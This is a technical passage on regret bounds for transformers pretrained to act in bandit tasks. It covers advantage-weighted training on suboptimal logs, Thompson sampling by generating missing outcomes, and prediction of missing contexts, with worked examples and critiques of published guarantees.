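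In the example with flawed copies, the last round replaces a flawed model with Thompson sampling. The two models always produce different trajectories, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, even though the final model is perfect. One more round would bring the distance to zero. A developer can check the distance by running $\tilde\theta$ and comparing both models' action probabilities on the histories it generates. The distance between whole trajectories is at most the sum of the average distances at each step. If these average 0.0003 over 200 steps, the trajectory distance is at most 0.06 and the extra term is at most 12.

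The statistical error in the proposition also needs correcting. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nT}$ because the proof treats all $nT$ labels as independent, but labels within a record are dependent, so only a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ is guaranteed.

### When the ideal model stops learning

Better histories do not help if the training target is a poor learning algorithm. The posterior mean, which is the target when a model trains with squared loss, can be one. Wang and colleagues' pricing example has two equally likely tasks. Expected demand at price $a$ is $2-a$ in the first and $0.8-0.2a$ in the second, so the best prices are 1 and 2. The ideal model starts with the average of these prices, 1.5. At this price, expected demand is 0.5 in both tasks and the noise is the same, so sales give no information about the task. The posterior therefore stays at one half, and the model charges 1.5 forever. Compared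 with charging the best price, it loses 0.25 in expected revenue per step in the first task and 0.05 in the second. In another example, a linear bandit, the ideal model loses half a unit of reward per step in both tasks.

This model has no imitation error, and training on its own histories would only confirm its choice. Occasional random prices would reveal the task, but this could take a long time. At a price of 1.6, expected demand is 0.4 in one task and 0.48 in the other, and with the example's noise it takes about 300 observations to shift the odds between the tasks by a factor of 2.7.

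Wang and colleagues never observed such stalling in their experiments. Their explanation is that the trained model's slight deviations from the ideal rule act as exploration. This is not very reassuring, since a more accurate model would explore less.

### Reweighting suboptimal labels

Many organisations have logs of ordinary decisions but no way to find the optimal action in each past task. Training on the logged actions would reproduce the quality of those decisions. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, propose the Decision Importance Transformer, which gives more weight to the better actions in the logs. It minimises

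$$-\sum_{i,h}\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat A(s_h^i,a_h^i)}{\eta}\right)\log M_\theta\big(a_h^i\mid s_h^i,D^i\big),$$

where $i$ runs over the logged histories $D^i$ and $h$ over their steps. $\hat A$ estimates the advantage of an action, which is the additional future reward from taking it instead of following the logged policy at that step. A smaller $\eta$ makes the weights more unequal.

If the task and the true advantages are known, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_b(a)\exp(A(a)/\eta)$, where $\pi_b$ is the logged policy. Dong and colleagues show that this policy maximises the average advantage minus $\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the logged policy, so it improves on the logged policy without moving too far from it.

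For two arms with mean rewards 0.7 and 0.4 and uniform logs, the advantages are 0.15 and −0.15. The table shows the ideal policy over 200 pulls. Choosing arms uniformly would give a regret of 30.

| $\eta$ | Probability of the better arm | Regret | $R$ for uniform histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 25.5 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 16.1 | $7\times10^{16}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.8 | $10^{52}$ |

The weights therefore improve the target, which reduces the expert's own regret in the bound. Because they leave the histories unchanged, $R$ increases as the target improves. A model trained this way may still have to act after histories missing from its training data.

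Estimating the advantages also introduces a source of error. The logs do not record which trajectories came from the same task, so Dong and colleagues cannot pool them by task. They instead train two more transformers to predict future reward from the earlier part of a trajectory, one with the current action and one without it. They estimate the advantage by subtracting the second prediction from the first. An estimate that is 0.1 too high makes the weight too large by a factor of 1.1 at $\eta=1$ and 2.7 at $\eta=0.1$.

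Their theoretical guarantee concerns improvement over the logged policy. With known advantages and tasks, the ideal policy's improvement in discounted total reward is at least

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,K-\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar A\sqrt{K/2},$$

averaged over tasks. $K$ is the divergence of the new policy from the logged one, $\bar A$ is the new policy's largest average advantage in any state, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later step's reward counts less. Dong and colleagues use $\gamma=0.8$ and $\eta=1$. In the two-armed example, these settings give a lower limit of −0.011, while the true improvement is 0.11. The formula thus fails to establish any improvement, even in this simple case. Its second term allows for changes in the states that the policy visits, which cannot happen in a bandit. A positive value would not limit regret either, since a policy can be better than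 poor logs and still be far from optimal.

In experiments on linear bandits with 20 arms, the model had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling over 200 steps, and only slightly higher regret than decision pretraining with optimal labels. The formula for the ideal policy does not explain this result. The best arm typically has an advantage of about 0.6, so at $\eta=1$ its weight is 1.8. Since the logs favoured randomly chosen arms, the ideal policy would pull the best arm only about 9% of the time. The model's low regret may depend on how it turns its probabilities into choices when deployed.

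In a navigation task with 20 new goals, the model started below decision pretraining and algorithm distillation but overtook both within 40 episodes. The same model without weights did poorly, so the weights helped. However, the logging policy for this task took the optimal action with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise acted randomly, so the data contained good actions even though average reward was below 30% of the optimum. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs logged policies with reasonable rewards and is unlikely to find near-optimal actions from purely random trajectories.

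### Predicting outcomes instead of actions

A model can also be trained to predict each action's reward, with a program then choosing the action. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, the model predicts an arm's next outcome from that arm's earlier outcomes and any prior information, such as the headline if the arm is a news article that a website might recommend.

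Before each decision, the model generates the outcomes that the learner has not seen, one at a time, until every arm has $T$ outcomes. The learner pulls the arm with the highest average in this completed table, then discards the generated outcomes and records the real one. If the predictions are perfect, this procedure is exact Thompson sampling.

Generating the whole sequence is essential because a prediction of only the next outcome doesn't show whether trying an arm would be informative. For example, a fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same unknown side both have a 0.5 probability of heads on the first toss, but only for the second coin does that toss reveal all later ones. As with squared loss, accurately predicting the wrong quantity can lead to regret that grows in proportion to $T$.

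Let $\ell(\hat p)$ be the model's expected log loss on one arm's full sequence of $T$ outcomes, and $\ell(p^*)$ the loss of a perfect model. For $A$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Corollary 7 in the paper's current version bounds the regret per decision by

$$\sqrt{\frac{A\log A}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac A2\big(\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\big)}.$$

The proof treats the learned model as a simulator of bandit tasks. The model's predictions are correct by definition in this simulator, so the program is exact Thompson sampling and the first term applies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and simulated tables of outcomes is $A$ times the excess loss. Any algorithm's trajectory depends only on the table and the algorithm's own randomness, so the divergence between real and simulated trajectories is no larger. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root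 of half this divergence, and the regret per decision differs between the simulator and reality by at most that distance.

The paper states the second step for any policy, not just Thompson sampling (Proposition 3), so one could pretrain a transformer on optimal actions inside the learned simulator and measure its regret there. If the true average regret in the simulator is 10 over 200 pulls, with five arms and an excess loss of 0.002 per arm, the regret in reality is at most $10+14=24$. This bound contains neither $R$ nor the transformer's covering number. The paper suggests such a combination of transformer and simulator because generating outcomes before every decision takes a lot of computation. In its experiments, the program generated only 500 outcomes per arm instead of the full number.

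### How the prediction penalty grows with the horizon

The second term of the bound is a penalty per decision, so total regret includes $T$ times this amount. How fast that contribution grows depends on the kind of error the model makes.

- If every predicted outcome has an excess loss of $\varepsilon$, the total excess loss is $\varepsilon T$, and the penalty adds up to $T^{1.5}\sqrt{A\varepsilon/2}$. With five arms and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the bound becomes vacuous by $T=4{,}000$.
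- If the model has only a wrong prior and updates correctly, the total excess loss is at most the divergence between the true prior and the model's, whatever the horizon. Suppose 1% of arms are unusually good and the model expects only 0.1%. The excess loss is then at most 0.014 per arm, which with five arms adds up to a penalty of 38 over 200 pulls and 375 over 2,000.
- To keep the total penalty at $\sqrt T$, the excess loss over the whole sequence must not exceed $2/(AT)$. For five arms and 200 pulls, this is 0.002, or 0.00001 per outcome.

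Regret can actually grow linearly in the second case. The paper gives an example in which regret per decision stays constant even though the prior is only slightly wrong. Thompson sampling rarely tries an arm that looks bad under its posterior, so it may never collect the data that would correct the error.

With real data, one can measure $\ell(\hat p)$ on new tasks but usually does not know $\ell(p^*)$. The model with the lower validation loss has the better guarantee, but the value of that guarantee is unknown without $\ell(p^*)$. In a simulation with known outcome probabilities, one can calculate both losses.

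### The data assumption that replaces the ratio

The theorem has no distribution ratio because the training data contains $T$ outcomes for every arm, including outcomes that no single learner would have seen. No context algorithm chose which arms to sample, so none could leave gaps in the data. Whichever arms the deployed program pulls, each arm's observed outcomes look like the start of a sequence in the training data.

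This also requires that each arm's outcomes be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability, and that different arms be independent. Independence excludes the pair of mirror-image tasks, in which a good result from one arm is evidence against the other.

Ordinary logs do not contain complete sequences because they record only the chosen action's outcome. To construct them, the paper proposes bootstrapping, which draws repeatedly from an arm's observed outcomes until there are $T$. This can badly distort the data if an arm has few pulls. Suppose every arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the logs contain two pulls of each arm. The two outcomes match half the time, so half of the bootstrapped sequences are all ones or all zeros. After one reward of 1, a model that fits these sequences perfectly assigns probability 0.75 to another, although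 the true probability is 0.5. Its excess loss is about 0.69 per arm at long horizons, which makes the bound vacuous for three or more arms.

An adaptive algorithm makes this worse because it stops pulling arms that start badly, so short records mostly reflect bad luck. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* lists how much data is needed, including data collected by a logged policy, as an open question. Its theorem covers decisions that depend on changing information (contexts), such as the user visiting a website, but assumes that the algorithm knows the distribution of this information. For the same excess loss per arm, its penalty is twice that of the version without contexts.

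In experiments with ten arms, the outcome-prediction method performed nearly as well as Thompson sampling with the true prior. It also worked on a news recommendation task built from about 11,000 real articles, where reading the headlines reduced the need for exploration. The contextual version performed well across 500 decisions. Models with lower prediction loss had lower regret, which is consistent with the theorem.

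### Predicting missing contexts

Yan, Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Learning with Incomplete Context*, use a pretrained model for a narrower purpose. A health app, for example, may see a patient's step count but not their stress level, while an earlier study recorded both. The model learns from the study to predict the missing information, and a version of UCB for linear rewards uses these predictions to choose actions. Total regret is at most of order

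$$d\sqrt T+\delta_0\,d^{1.5}\,T,$$

apart from logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features in the reward model and $\delta_0$ measures the prediction error.

Here too, the error term contains no distribution ratio, and for a fixed model it grows in proportion to $T$. Actions do not affect the contexts, so their distribution is the same in a study without interventions as in the later task, and no ratio is needed. The algorithm learns about rewards during deployment and does not need complete reward sequences in advance.

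Yan and colleagues also calculate how much data this requires. If the missing feature is a smooth function of $d_S$ observed features plus noise, $\delta_0$ shrinks at the rate $N^{-\beta/(2\beta+d_S)}$, where $N$ is the number of earlier records and $\beta$ measures the smoothness. With $\beta=1$ and four observed features, keeping the error term on the order of $\sqrt T$ takes about $T^3$ records, or 8 million at $T=200$, ignoring constants and $d$. With one observed feature, about 2,800 are enough. A lower bound with nearly the same dependence on $N$ shows that this data requirement is largely unavoidable.

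Yan and colleagues state their theorem against a player who sees the full context, but the bound cannot hold in general against that player. Suppose the missing feature is a fair coin toss, one action gives a reward of 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the other gives the reverse. A player who sees the coin gets 1 per step, while a player who doesn't gets 0 on average, so expected regret over $T$ steps is $T$ even with perfect predictions of the coin's probabilities. The bound makes sense against the best player who sees only the observed features. In their synthetic experiments, the missing feature adds the same amount to the reward of every action, so both benchmarks give the same regret.

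The table lists the options, with the terms of the regret bound that each one affects.

| Choice | What it needs | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete expert trajectories | A reduced expert that one can run | $R$, to at most $1/\alpha$ | Imitation error and the powers of $T$ |
| The model's own histories | Simulated tasks with known optimal actions | The mismatch between training and deployment histories | Imitation error and the change between the last two models |
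| Advantage weights | Logs of reasonably good decisions | The expert's own regret | $R$, imitation error and errors in the estimated advantages |
| Outcome prediction | Complete outcome sequences for independent arms | $R$, which no longer appears | A prediction penalty that grows at least in proportion to $T$ for a fixed imperfect model |
| Prediction of missing contexts | Complete earlier contexts that actions do not affect | The loss from ignoring missing features | A prediction penalty proportional to $T$ and the loss from unpredictable features |
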